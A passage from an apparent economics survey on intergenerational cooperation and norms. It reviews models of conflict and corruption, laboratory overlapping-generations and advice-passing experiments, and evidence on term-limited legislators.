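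Making mistakes rarer reduces conflict only slightly. If players misread only 0.2 per cent of friendly moves, spirals start less often, but a move that looks hostile is stronger evidence that the other group is hostile, so players wait until period 67 before trying a friendly move. Two peaceful groups spend about 6.5 per cent of their time in conflict, compared with 7.7 per cent when mistakes are ten times as common. Conflict disappears only if the initial fear that the other group is hostile also becomes very small.

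If a group learned that its own player had started the conflict, it would make peace at once, because the other side's retaliation would reveal nothing about that side's intentions. Longer memories don't necessarily provide this knowledge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that players who see any fixed number of past signals still restart cooperation infinitely often, though no longer at regular intervals. They cite Northern Ireland and Colombia as examples of conflicts that eventually ended, but these cases don't establish that fading evidence ended them.

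### Time, leadership or incentives

Whether time alone can end a bad norm depends on what people do when they have no useful evidence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a player who learns nothing from a conflict returns to the original belief that the other group is probably peaceful, and so tries a friendly move. In Tirole's corrupt equilibrium, a client with no evidence against an official is right to be suspicious, because most opportunists are cheating. Time doesn't end the corruption, because each new cohort gives clients the same reason for suspicion.

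The models also differ on how long a change in incentives must last. Acemoglu and Jackson note that any past event can take the place of a prominent action if everyone knows about it. So in the example with a loss of 2, a well-known campaign that made one generation cooperate could establish a lasting norm of cooperation. In Tirole's model, a one-year campaign was not enough, because the guilty officials were still in office when it ended. A brief campaign is therefore more promising where people deal only with their immediate predecessors and successors than where old and new members work side by side and outsiders can't tell them apart.

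In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better incentives shorten a conflict but aren't necessary to end it. If mutual friendliness were worth 4 instead of 3 in the example, a player would try a friendly move in period 5 instead of period 7.

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to sustain when players choose separately how to treat each partner. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, players respond to one partner and then make a new move towards another, who never sees the response. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, they would therefore always defect in the response, so nobody would have a reason to make a friendly move. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, players must treat both partners the same way, so defecting on a predecessor also means defecting on a successor, who may retaliate. Cooperation can therefore survive if signals are accurate and players care enough about their successors.

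## Laboratory games with staggered membership

In the models of how norms persist, a community inherits its expectations from earlier events. Experimenters can have strangers start an overlapping-generations game in a laboratory with no history, and measure how often they cooperate, as theory shows they could.

### Imitating a game without end

Cooperation in the theory depends on there always being another newcomer, but a laboratory session has to end. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), in *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, told their subjects which period would be the last. Cooperation then unravels from the end and is not an equilibrium, as Helland, Hovi and Monkerud (2012) point out in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?*

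Offerman and colleagues used a random stopping rule so that subjects wouldn't know which period would be the last. But the number of subjects limits how long a game can run, so in principle cooperation could still unravel backward from the last possible period. To make that period hard to identify, they ran two lines of players at once, which kept subjects from inferring a line's length from the number of people in the room. They also paid the last player a fixed amount regardless of that player's choice, so the risk of being last gave nobody a reason to defect.

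In some experiments on money, subjects re-enter the game after their lives in it end. This lets a small group fill more generations, but Helland and colleagues object that it makes the game much more complicated than the models. Players who expect to return may also have reasons to cooperate that players leaving for good lack.

Helland and colleagues instead had computer programs play the newcomers in the final periods. Subjects knew that the programs followed a trigger strategy, so even the last human players could expect their successors to respond to what they did. The drawback is that knowing the programs' strategy also gives subjects a hint about how they should play.

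None of these methods allows many generations. Offerman and colleagues' lines had between 7 and 12 players. In the public goods experiment in *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015), sessions with 30 people lasted nearly two hours, but each position in a group had only three or four successive occupants. In the example of Tirole's model, clients needed 12 years to regain their trust in officials after a single bad year. A laboratory game would usually end before such a recovery.

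### Gifts with and without monitoring

Van der Heijden and colleagues studied a game with two players per period, in which only the young player makes a choice. They varied what players knew about earlier transfers. Under Hammond's rule for pensions, this information should matter a great deal, because young people can't refuse a transfer to an undeserving old person if they don't know who is undeserving.

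Helland and colleagues report that knowledge of the game's history explained neither the level of contributions nor their variation. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, a discussion paper on the same question, reports similar results. Transfers were fairly high even among experienced players, who showed only weak signs of rewarding or punishing what earlier generations had done. The paper concludes that subjects cared more about the benefit of transfers to the whole group than about the chance to reward and punish.

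These results suggest that people give for reasons other than Hammond's, but they are a weak test of his rule because everyone knew which period was last.

A central assumption of Samuelson's model is that people cannot store anything for old age. *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997) dropped this assumption and let subjects choose between transfers and savings. Subjects who could save gradually opted out of transfers. A player who saves for old age does not have to trust a successor, so a chain of gifts may last only while people cannot save.

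### Writing down a strategy

Offerman and colleagues had 77 subjects play Hammond's game for payoffs in Dutch guilders. The researchers called the choices A and B to avoid suggesting that one was cooperative.

| Player's choice | Successor cooperates | Successor defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 50 | 15 |
| **Defects** | 70 | 30 |

A common measure of how strongly payoffs favour cooperation is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Here it is (50 − 30)/(70 − 15) = 0.36. It was 0.39 in van der Heijden and colleagues' experiment and is 0.40 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs here favoured cooperation only slightly less than in those games.

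Each subject made at most one choice, knowing what everyone earlier in the line had chosen. Before playing, subjects wrote down a strategy that specified a choice for every position in the line and every possible history. A die roll determined whether the written strategies or the actual choices counted for payment.

Only 5 of 31 choices (16 per cent) were cooperative, and no cooperative choice was followed by another. The researchers then ran the game with other subjects and gave them a recommendation from a participant in an earlier session, which was to cooperate if everyone before them had cooperated and to defect otherwise. It came with an explanation of why following this rule would be in each player's interest if the others did too. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices (37 per cent).

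The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Players in the same line influence one another, so each treatment provided just four independent observations. With so few, the two-sided p-value could not have been below about 0.03, even if every line with the recommendation had been more cooperative than every line without it.

The written strategies show more clearly what changed.

| Strategy | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
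|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 28 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| The recommended rule | – | 8 |
| Another kind of trigger strategy | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |

Without the recommendation, 33 of 39 subjects ignored the past, while 20 of the 38 who received it wrote a strategy that rewarded cooperation. Most subjects who devised their own trigger strategies made them more forgiving than the recommended rule and responded mainly to the previous player. But most were also more cautious, and defected if they had to choose first in the line. Only two subjects in the experiment used a version of Hammond's distinction between justified and unjustified refusals.

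These figures come from the 1998 working paper. In the version published in 2001, Offerman and colleagues conclude more negatively that most subjects used strategies independent of history, even with the recommendation. The working paper's bare majority for trigger strategies is therefore weak evidence.

### Why the recommendation was not enough

Players who heard the recommendation did respond to the past. They cooperated 60 per cent of the time after a cooperative choice and 29 per cent of the time after a defection. However, this difference was too small to make cooperation profitable. Suppose a successor cooperates with probability p after cooperation and r after defection. A player then expects 15 + 35p from cooperating and 30 + 40r from defecting, so cooperation pays only if

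35p − 40r ≥ 15.

With p at 0.60, r could be at most 0.15. At the observed rates, the left-hand side is only about 9. Cooperators earned 36 guilders on average, and defectors earned 42.50.

Some of this leniency came from subjects who changed their minds. On five occasions, a subject who had chosen the recommended rule on paper cooperated in the live game when the rule required defection. The researchers suggest that these subjects recognized how harsh the rule was only when they had to apply it.

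Stricter punishment would not have helped much. The researchers simulated a million random orderings of the written strategies. With the recommendation, cooperation started at 37 per cent and soon fell to 7 per cent, while without it cooperation stayed at about 18 per cent. Cooperation fell under the recommendation because 16 of the 38 players always defected. There is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is among the first five to choose, and once that player defects, everyone who follows the recommended rule defects for the rest of the game.

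Replacing the recommended rule with tit-for-tat raised long-run cooperation to only 9 per cent. Using Hammond's rule instead raised the average to 23 per cent, because players could punish a defector without becoming targets themselves. But players who followed Hammond's rule earned 34.4 guilders on average, compared with 36 for those who always defected, and their payoffs varied more. So although the rule helped the group, an individual in this population had no reason to adopt it.

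### Low cooperation and the folk theorems

A cooperation rate of 16 per cent is consistent with the theory behind Hammond's game, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. A player who expects successors to ignore the past does best by defecting, and most of these subjects would have been right to expect that.

The results count against Hammond's view that players will coordinate on the cooperative equilibrium. Subjects might have learned to do so if they had played the game many times. Offerman and colleagues cite an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people learned a sort of trigger strategy by playing many finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. But repeated play did not increase cooperation in van der Heijden and colleagues' overlapping-generations game. Offerman and colleagues also doubt that such learning is relevant to pensions and families, since people who find out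 in old age that their children won't support them can't go back and treat their own parents differently.

### Replacing one member or both

Xu and Potters (2018) compared staggered with simultaneous replacement in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*. They replaced one member each period in some two-member organizations and both members at the same time in others. The experiments on Hammond's game, which has only one active player per period, do not make this comparison.

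This is the difference between Ben and Carla, whose memberships are staggered, and a pair who arrive and leave together. Only staggered players can cooperate in equilibrium, and even then only the young, who make half of all choices, do so.

Xu and Potters found at best weak support for the idea that overlap promotes cooperation. Newcomers to staggered organizations took the organization's history into account, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but this was not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

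These results are compatible because newcomers can respond to history too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile. In the running example, Ben gives up 1 when young for the chance of 4 more when old. Without discounting, he needs his cooperation to raise the probability that Carla cooperates by at least 25 percentage points. If newcomers cooperate 40 per cent of the time after cooperation and 25 per cent after defection, an experimenter with enough data would detect the 15-point difference, but Ben would still do better to defect.

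Ben must also anticipate Carla's response. A newcomer can react to what others did earlier without thinking about the future, but a young player who cooperates for strategic reasons has to predict how someone who has not yet arrived will react. The strategies in Offerman and colleagues' experiment suggest that few people make this prediction unprompted. After that experiment, subjects who had not received the recommendation agreed most strongly that it is always best to defect, whatever earlier participants chose. Those who had received it agreed most strongly that their own choice affected their successor's.

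The comparison may also understate the effect of the incentives that overlap creates. People often cooperate in short games even though backward induction predicts that they won't, so overlap has less room to increase cooperation. Overlap may even discourage some of this voluntary cooperation, because a newcomer paired with someone about to leave has less reason to hope for generosity than someone whose partner started at the same time.

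So the result is evidence against expecting staggered replacement alone to produce cooperation. It is weaker evidence about organizations with long careers, because the theory predicts that members of those organizations can cooperate for most of their stay.

### Newcomers to a public goods game

Duffy and Lafky found a clearer effect of overlap, but in a game where the theory predicts none. Their 152 subjects played in groups of four. In each period, every member received 100 tokens to divide between a private account and a public one. Each token in the private account paid its owner 10 cents, and each token in the public account paid all four members 4 cents apiece. Each member would earn $16 per period if everyone contributed everything, and $10 if nobody contributed. But each contributed token cost its owner a net 6 cents, so contributing nothing was the dominant strategy.

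In the fixed groups, the same four people played for 12 periods. The changing groups played for 36 periods, and a newcomer replaced one member every three periods. Most members of these groups also played for 12 periods, but those at the start and end of the session played for fewer. Newcomers learned nothing about earlier contributions.

Subjects in both treatments began with similar expectations and similar generosity, but those in changing groups reduced their contributions more slowly.

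| Share of tokens contributed | Fixed groups | Changing groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a member's first period | 48.9% | 44.1% | 0.64 |
| Over all periods | 22.5% | 26.5% | 0.67 |
| In a member's twelfth and last period | 4.9% | 16.2% | 0.02 |

In Duffy and Lafky's regressions, contributions fell by about 2.9 percentage points per period of membership in fixed groups and 1.5 points in changing groups. Comparing by length of membership matters because a group that keeps admitting generous newcomers would look more cooperative over time even if each member's contributions declined as usual.

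A trigger strategy can't explain the slower decline. The session had a fixed end and newcomers couldn't see what had happened before they joined, so the only equilibrium in both treatments was to contribute nothing. Existing members also didn't make a fresh start whenever somebody arrived, since they gave no more in those periods than in others.

Duffy and Lafky think many subjects were conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. In a fixed group, such people see contributions fall and reduce their own, which makes the others reduce theirs. In a changing group, a newcomer who still expects everyone to contribute about half their tokens interrupts this decline, and older members respond to the newcomer's generosity. Subjects in both treatments did give more after others had given more in the previous period.

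Another possible reason is that everyone in a fixed group reaches the last period together. A member leaving a changing group knows that the other three will usually stay, and so has less reason to expect them to stop contributing. Period 36 provides a rough test, because the changing groups ended then and all four members were in their last period. Contributions in that period were 11 per cent, no longer significantly different from the 5 per cent in the last period of the fixed groups. But contributions had already been low in several earlier periods, and the last few members had short stays, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

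The experiment shows that turnover can sustain generosity for a while without any prospect of reward. This mechanism depends on newcomers who have not yet become disappointed, and it differs from the one Xu and Potters tested.

### A reward for the last period

Helland and colleagues tested whether a reward could keep group members contributing in their last period, in an experiment with 80 students. Each group had three members at a time, and a full stay lasted three periods. In each period, each member could keep 100 units of experimental money or contribute them, which gave 60 units to every member, including the contributor.

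In half of the groups, the two remaining members could give the departing member a prize of 50, at no cost to themselves, if both voted for it. A departing member who contributed lost 40 without the prize but gained 10 with it. The researchers had in mind political parties, which can reward retiring politicians with ambassadorships or seats on boards.

| Share who contributed | No prize | Prize possible |
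|---|---|---|
| Members with periods left to serve | 46% | 70% |
| Departing members | 15% | 75% |

The prize had a large and highly significant effect on departing members. The difference for the others was not significant (p = 0.15).

Without a prize, the drop from 46 to 15 per cent fits the theory's prediction that younger members work and the oldest shirks. But the younger members contributed much less than the cooperative equilibrium requires, despite strong incentives to contribute. If everybody followed the equilibrium, a newcomer would earn 460 over three periods, compared with 360 for one who never contributed.

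The prize also did not work as the theory describes. Under the trigger strategy, remaining members withhold the prize once anyone has broken the agreement, so a departing member should then stop contributing. But in groups where the agreement had broken down, 57 per cent of departing members contributed when prizes were possible, compared with 7 per cent when they were not.

Gift exchange between the departing member and the others may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because 42 per cent still contributed in the last two periods after a breakdown, when subjects knew that the computer programs would block any prize. Helland and colleagues suggest that the mere existence of the prize drew attention to cooperation. A retirement reward may therefore work even if members don't apply it strictly, though the effect could fade as people learn that the reward is not available.

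### Leaving resources to people who cannot repay

In all these games, players share a group with their successors or depend on their successors' choices. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) removed both connections. The researchers recruited people online in generations of five, and each generation took from a pool of 100 units before the next arrived. Each person could take up to 20 units. If the group took 50 units or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. Otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

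A selfish player takes 20 units, because nobody who comes later can reward restraint, but 68 per cent of people who decided individually took 10 units or less. This did not save the resource, because one greedy member could ruin it. Of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only 4 had been preserved, and none survived to a fourth generation.

In a later version of the game, each generation voted. Every member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until the game ended. Selfish players would still have voted for 20 units, so the vote worked only because most players cared about later generations or about doing their share.

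Much of the improvement came from using the median of people's choices. If 68 per cent of people are willing to take 10 units or less, a randomly formed group of five has only about a 15 per cent chance that all its members are willing, but an 81 per cent chance that at least three are, which is enough to make the median sustainable. Voting also raised the share who proposed 10 units or less to 88 per cent, which increases the chance of a sustainable median to almost 99 per cent. People who were willing to hold back no longer had to fear that others in their generation would take more.

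Pools were much less likely to survive when the vote bound only three of the five members, and the other two took what they liked, than when it bound all five. In simulations based on the participants' choices, Hauser and colleagues found that 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three members.

A later experiment confirmed that voting helps under harder conditions. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, lowered the sustainable total to 40 units and the chance of another generation to 70 per cent. Among 415 participants who made decisions, generations preserved the pool 17 per cent of the time without a vote and 88 per cent with one. When participants knew only that the sustainable total was between 30 and 50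 units, the rates were 23 and 85 per cent.

Balmford and colleagues also used simulations to separate the two effects of voting. They took the choices people made without a vote and calculated what would have happened if each group had received its median choice.

| Pools preserved per generation, in simulations | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, with the median applied to everyone | 33% | 56% |
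| Choices made under a vote | 90% | 78% |

With a known limit, most of the improvement came from people becoming more restrained when they knew the result would bind everyone, whereas with an uncertain limit, most of it came from overruling those who wanted to take too much.

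## Laboratory games in which players advise their successors

In Offerman and colleagues' experiment, a recommendation from an earlier participant raised cooperation, but players in each line left no advice of their own. In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2000) let every player advise the next one, so advice could spread, change or die out over many generations.

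In an intergenerational game, a small group plays once or for a fixed number of rounds and then leaves for good. New players take their places. Each departing player writes to a successor and later receives half of what that successor earns.

The generations never overlap, so nobody can reward or punish a predecessor the way Carla rewards or punishes Ben in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schotter and Sopher regard the design as a limiting case of an overlapping-generations game. The past affects newcomers only through what they see of it and what their advisers tell them.

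The payment makes players care less about the future than dynastic preferences would. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who defects on a cooperator gains 2. If cooperation then ends for good, the successor gets 1 instead of 3, and the defector loses half the difference, or 1. The threat of a permanent breakdown therefore wouldn't deter the laboratory player, though it would be just enough to deter a dynasty with a discount factor of 1/2.

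### Advice and history in a coordination game

Schotter and Sopher's subjects played a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Payoffs are in francs worth 4 cents each, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 1** | 150, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses 2** | 0, 0 | 50, 150 |

Each pair played once. Before choosing, players read a suggested choice and a message from their own predecessor. They knew that the other player had also received advice, but not what it was. They could look through the choices of all earlier generations, and they earned a little extra for accurately predicting the other player's choice.

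This line ran for 81 generations. After generation 52, Schotter and Sopher started two more lines from the same history. In one, newcomers still received advice but saw only the previous generation's choices. In the other, they saw the whole history but received no advice.

| What newcomers received | Generations | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full history | 81 | 47 (58%) |
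| Advice and the previous generation's choices | 80 | 39 (49%) |
| The full history without advice | 66 | 19 (29%) |

Players who had only the history coordinated no more often than the 37.5 per cent expected of players who ignored the past and randomized as the mixed equilibrium requires. In the published version, *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (2003), Schotter and Sopher again emphasize word-of-mouth learning.

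The first row of the table overstates the benefit of having both advice and history, because it includes the generations before the lines separated. In the last 36 generations of that line, only 16 pairs (44 per cent) coordinated. It is fairer to compare the two later lines, at 49 and 29 per cent. Even so, each condition is a single line in which one generation influences the next, so this is closer to comparing three societies than 227 independent pairs.

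### Why players listened

The players' predictions help to explain why history wasn't enough. A player should choose their own favourite outcome if there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the other player will go along with it. Most players in the first line thought the chance was higher than that, and only 26 of the 81 row players and 15 of the 81 column players made predictions that would have justified giving way. Two players who act on such optimism usually choose different outcomes and get nothing.

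Schotter and Sopher calculated what would have happened if everyone had chosen the best reply to their own prediction. This rule reproduced only 16 of the line's 47 coordinated outcomes, while a rule of always following advice reproduced 30. The best-reply rule was better at reproducing the clashes.

Players followed about 70 per cent of the advice they received. They followed it 81 per cent of the time when it matched the best reply to their prediction of how others would play, and 52 per cent of the time when it didn't. They made these predictions after reading the advice, so the advice influenced their choices beyond any effect it had on the beliefs they reported.

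This is puzzling because the advisers were hardly experts. They had played once, and the advice they had received was the only thing they knew that their successors couldn't see. Economists usually use "social learning" to mean inferring what other people know from their behaviour. Schotter compares that meaning with his own in his chapter *Conventions, Social Learning, and Intergenerational Games* (2023).

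Part of the answer may be that the two advisers in a pair had just experienced the same outcome. After both had chosen 2, all 31 column players and 28 of the 31 row players recommended choosing 2 again. After both had chosen 1, all 16 row players and 14 of the 16 column players recommended 1. A newcomer whose adviser says to repeat the last outcome can therefore guess that the other adviser has said the same.

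Advice of this kind is better at preserving a convention than at starting one. It was much less useful after a clash in which each player had insisted on their own preferred outcome. Among the 27 pairs of advisers who had clashed in this way, 18 row players and 15 column players recommended giving way. If newcomers followed advice drawn independently in these proportions, they would coordinate only 48 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if each tossed a coin.

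### How conventions broke

No convention in the first line lasted to the end.

| Generations | Row's favourite | Column's favourite | No coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| 25–45 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 46–66 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 67–81 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The first period includes nine consecutive pairs who chose the column player's favourite outcome. Row players then resisted that outcome. From generation 25 to generation 66, they chose option 1 in 32 of the 42 games, and in 19 of those 32 they got nothing because the column player chose option 2.

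They had little financial reason to resist. A row player who conforms gets 50, plus another 25 if the successor also conforms, for a total of 75. One who rebels against a firm convention gets nothing now. Even if the rebellion makes the successor's opponent switch, the rebel receives only half of the successor's 150, which is also 75. Rebelling is worthwhile only for someone who cares about later generations or hopes that the current opponent will switch too.

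After an outcome that favoured the column player, the next pair repeated it 19 times out of 30. In the other eleven games, the row player chose 1. Three of these row players were following advice, and the other eight were ignoring advice to conform. The column player also chose 1 in four of the eleven games, so the row players who chose 1 averaged 55 francs, compared with 50 for those who conformed.

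Players also followed advice more readily when it favoured them. In Schotter and Sopher's statistical model, a player whose advice matches the other side's choices over the last four generations follows it with probability 0.93 if it points to their own favourite outcome and 0.69 if it points to the other player's. Advisers on the losing side seem to have recognized that they needed to persuade. In the first 24 generations, 14 row players but only 4 column players justified their advice by what the other player was likely to do or think. Many messages contained nothing useful, such as one row player's, which read only "May the force be with you".

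None of the messages described a punishment for departing from a convention, and advisers almost never looked beyond the next choice. They could have recommended a trigger strategy or something like Hammond's rule, but they didn't. They had less need for such rules than players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, because in a coordination game a player who departs from a convention that others follow already gets nothing.

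### Bargaining and trust

In the same sessions, subjects also played an ultimatum game and a trust game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 francs and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

Responders who care only about their own earnings in that one game should accept any positive offer. Here they also have a small reason to reject low offers, since a rejection may lead to better offers for their successors. But a responder who rejects 20 francs receives only half of the successor's gain, so the next offer would have to be more than 40 francs higher to make the rejection worthwhile. *Advice and behavior in intergenerational ultimatum games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2007) presents advice as a way for a convention about offers to form.

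In the trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a returner. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the returner decides how much to give back. A selfish returner keeps everything, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. Schotter and Sopher (2006), in *Trust and trustworthiness in games*, found that advice made senders send less but returners give back more.

Advice therefore made senders less cooperative and returners more so. The senders' caution was probably good for them, since sending money didn't pay on average. Self-interest doesn't explain the returners' generosity as easily, because each franc returned is a franc lost. Schotter and Sopher found evidence that trustworthiness leads to trust, but no evidence of the reverse. A generous returner may therefore help the next returner by encouraging the next sender. As in the ultimatum game, though, the returner would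 break even only if each extra franc given back raised the successor's earnings by 2 francs.

### Who else has heard the advice

Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, varied how widely players shared advice. Groups of five played for ten rounds. In each round, every member divided 10 tokens between a private account and a public one. The researchers doubled the tokens in the public account and divided them equally, so each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, who lost 0.6. Each member would earn 20 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

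Chaudhuri and colleagues compared three ways of passing on advice with a condition that had none:

- With private advice, each newcomer read only what their own predecessor had written.
- With public advice, all five newcomers received a sheet with all five messages.
- With commonly known advice, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The table gives the share of tokens that players contributed in experiments in New Zealand, the United States and India.

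| Advice | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 35.5% | 50.4% |
| Private | 67.8% | 24.1% | 47.8% |
| Public | 64.5% | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Commonly known | 75% | 46.1% | 64.4% |

The researchers adjusted for location and the previous round's contributions and found that only commonly known advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. The very low figure for public advice comes from only seven groups in two chains of generations.

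Results in the different conditions grew more different as each generation advised the next, although all the chains in each experiment began with messages from the same first group.

| Advice | Contributions in generations 1, 2 and 3 | Average number of tokens recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 48%, 58%, 55% | 6.8, 7.9, 6.3 |
| Public | 38%, 31%, 15% | 7.0, 3.0, 3.4 |
| Commonly known | 63%, 75%, 70% | 8.4, 8.8, 9.3 |

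When the experimenter read the advice aloud, players contributed more and then wrote more encouraging advice. Close to 60 per cent of them told their successors to contribute all 10 tokens. In the public condition, the most common advice was to contribute nothing, which nearly 40 per cent recommended. Players can therefore pass on disappointment as well as cooperation through their advice.

To separate the effect of reading aloud from that of better advice, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave eight new groups the same sheet of five messages, which recommended an average of 7.6 tokens for round 1. The four groups that also heard the messages contributed 64.5 per cent of their tokens, and the four that only read them contributed 51.5 per cent. This difference of 13 percentage points is about half of the 27-point gap between the original conditions, so both reading the advice aloud and its wording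 seem to matter.

The evidence for the 13-point effect is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0015 suggests. With only four independent groups in each condition, as in Offerman and colleagues' experiment, the p-value couldn't be that low unless the researchers counted rounds or members of the same group as separate observations.

### Why the payment cannot explain the difference

Advisers earned half of what their successors earned, so their incentives differed between the private and public conditions. A private adviser can influence only one player, who earns 0.6 tokens more for each token withheld. A purely selfish adviser would therefore recommend contributing nothing, unless one member's generosity could encourage the others. Public advice reaches all five newcomers, so it may persuade the whole group. If every member contributes one more token, each gives up 1 and gets back 2, so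 the adviser gains by recommending high contributions.

But this incentive is the same whether or not the experimenter reads the advice aloud. It can't explain why players in the public condition recommended much less than those in the commonly known condition, and less than those in the private one.

The payment also cannot easily support a threat to stop contributing if the previous generation misbehaved. All five advisers earn more if the newcomers contribute, so selfish advisers would hide any misbehaviour. Lagunoff and Matsui identified the same problem with public messages.

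A better explanation is conditional cooperation, which Duffy and Lafky also thought influenced behaviour in their groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues classified 53 per cent of players as conditional cooperators because their first contribution was within one token of what they expected the group to average. Another 32 per cent contributed above that range, and 15 per cent below it. For conditional cooperators, the game resembles a coordination game in which either high or low contributions can persist. Advice can then be useful even if it contains no new information about the payoffs, because it changes what players expect of one another.

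The results fit this explanation. The correlation between what players expected after receiving advice and what they contributed in round 1 was 0.72 when the advice was commonly known, compared with about 0.55 in the other two conditions. In later rounds, players in every condition who had contributed more than their group's average tended to cut back. Those who had contributed less than the average raised their contributions significantly only when advice was commonly known, so nearly all the adjustment in the other groups was downward.

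It's less clear what reading the advice aloud adds. In the public condition, the experimenter had already read everyone instructions saying that all five players were looking at the same advice, so in principle this was already common knowledge. But players couldn't be sure the others had read the advice carefully, and hearing it together removes most of that doubt. Advice in the experimenter's voice may also sound like an endorsement or be harder to ignore, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities from the effect of common knowledge.

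### When one doubter is enough

Common knowledge should matter even more in a minimum-effort game, where the lowest effort in the group determines how much everyone benefits. The game's equilibria range from bad to good for everyone, so group members, unlike the row and column players, agree on which is best. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) studied private, almost common and common knowledge of advice in this game. Groups reached the best outcome when advice was common knowledge.

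An example shows why weaker forms of advice can fail. Suppose each of eight players chooses an effort of 1 or 7 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Each player gets 7 if all choose 7 and 1 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets −5. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all seven others will do so is at least 50 per cent, which means each of them must be about 91 per cent likely to choose 7.

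Suppose everyone receives private advice to choose 7, and each person follows it with 70 per cent probability, about the rate in the game between row and column players. The chance that all seven people follow it is 8 per cent. A player who understands this should choose 1, even knowing that the advice would be excellent if everyone followed it. Better arguments in the message won't help unless the player expects them to persuade the others.

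This comparison also suggests why private advice could help players in the coordination game but not contributors to a public good. In the coordination game, each player had to anticipate only one other person, and the last outcome usually indicated what that person's adviser would say. In the public goods game, each player had to anticipate four others, who might have been advised to contribute anything from 0 to 10 tokens and were free to ignore the advice. Reading the advice aloud had the same effect as a prominent action in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, where players cooperate more readily if they know that others have seen the same thing.

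### Advice in longer-lasting communities

In the coordination and minimum-effort games, players benefit from following good advice if the others follow it too. In the public goods game, each player would earn more by ignoring the advice while the others followed it. Contributions in that game fell over the ten rounds even when the advice was common knowledge, and the advice players received had no significant effect on their last-round contributions. Success in the minimum-effort game is therefore not evidence that advice can keep people cooperating when they would earn more by defecting.

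These experiments also give advisers a direct stake in their successors' earnings. Neither the coordination experiment nor the public goods experiment compared advisers who had this stake with advisers who didn't, so they don't show how helpful people would be without it.

The public goods experiment ran for at most six generations in any condition. The coordination experiment ran much longer, and its conventions lasted for a while and then broke, so three generations of high contributions do not show that a norm is permanent. In both games, earlier choices affected newcomers only through information and expectations. *Inter-Generational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2013) applied the design to problems such as climate change, where one generation's choices also change the conditions the next one faces.

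Because generations never overlapped, newcomers couldn't compare what their advisers said with what they did. When advice was commonly known, players contributed an average of 4.6 tokens in their last round, yet the third generation recommended 9.3 for their successors' first round. In the public condition, the corresponding figures were 0.9 and 3.4. In an organization where people retire at different times, newcomers would hear an older colleague recommend hard work and then watch that colleague shirk before leaving.

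## What retirements, pensions and family support show

Offerman and colleagues could ask their subjects to write down what they would do after every possible history, but researchers studying legislatures or families can see only what people did after the one history that occurred. None of the studies in this section therefore observes an equilibrium strategy. Researchers can still test whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts when someone's last period approaches, or when the state takes over support that children used to give.

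### Legislators in their last term

In Cremer's theory, the oldest member of an organization shirks. Retiring politicians are a natural test of this. Lott (1987), in *Political cheating*, found that being in their last term affected how often members of the US Congress voted, but not which way they voted.

The weakness of this comparison is that politicians choose when to retire. They often decide before they announce it, so their record before the announcement may already show the effect of leaving. Those who stay in office until they retire may also be the ones who agreed with their voters all along, so they have no reason to vote differently at the end.

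Legislators who reach a term limit must give up their seats whether or not they want to. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) studied 14 US states with such limits. They measured how each legislator's behavior changed between earlier terms and the final one, and compared that with the change among colleagues who could still run again.

| Measure | Average | Change in the final term |
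|---|---|---|
| Votes missed | About 10% | 2.7 percentage points more |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | 1.3 to 1.6 fewer |
| Index of committee duties | 3.8 | 0.3 lower |

These declines are modest. These legislators still cast about 87 per cent of their votes, whereas the oldest member of the four-person team did no work.

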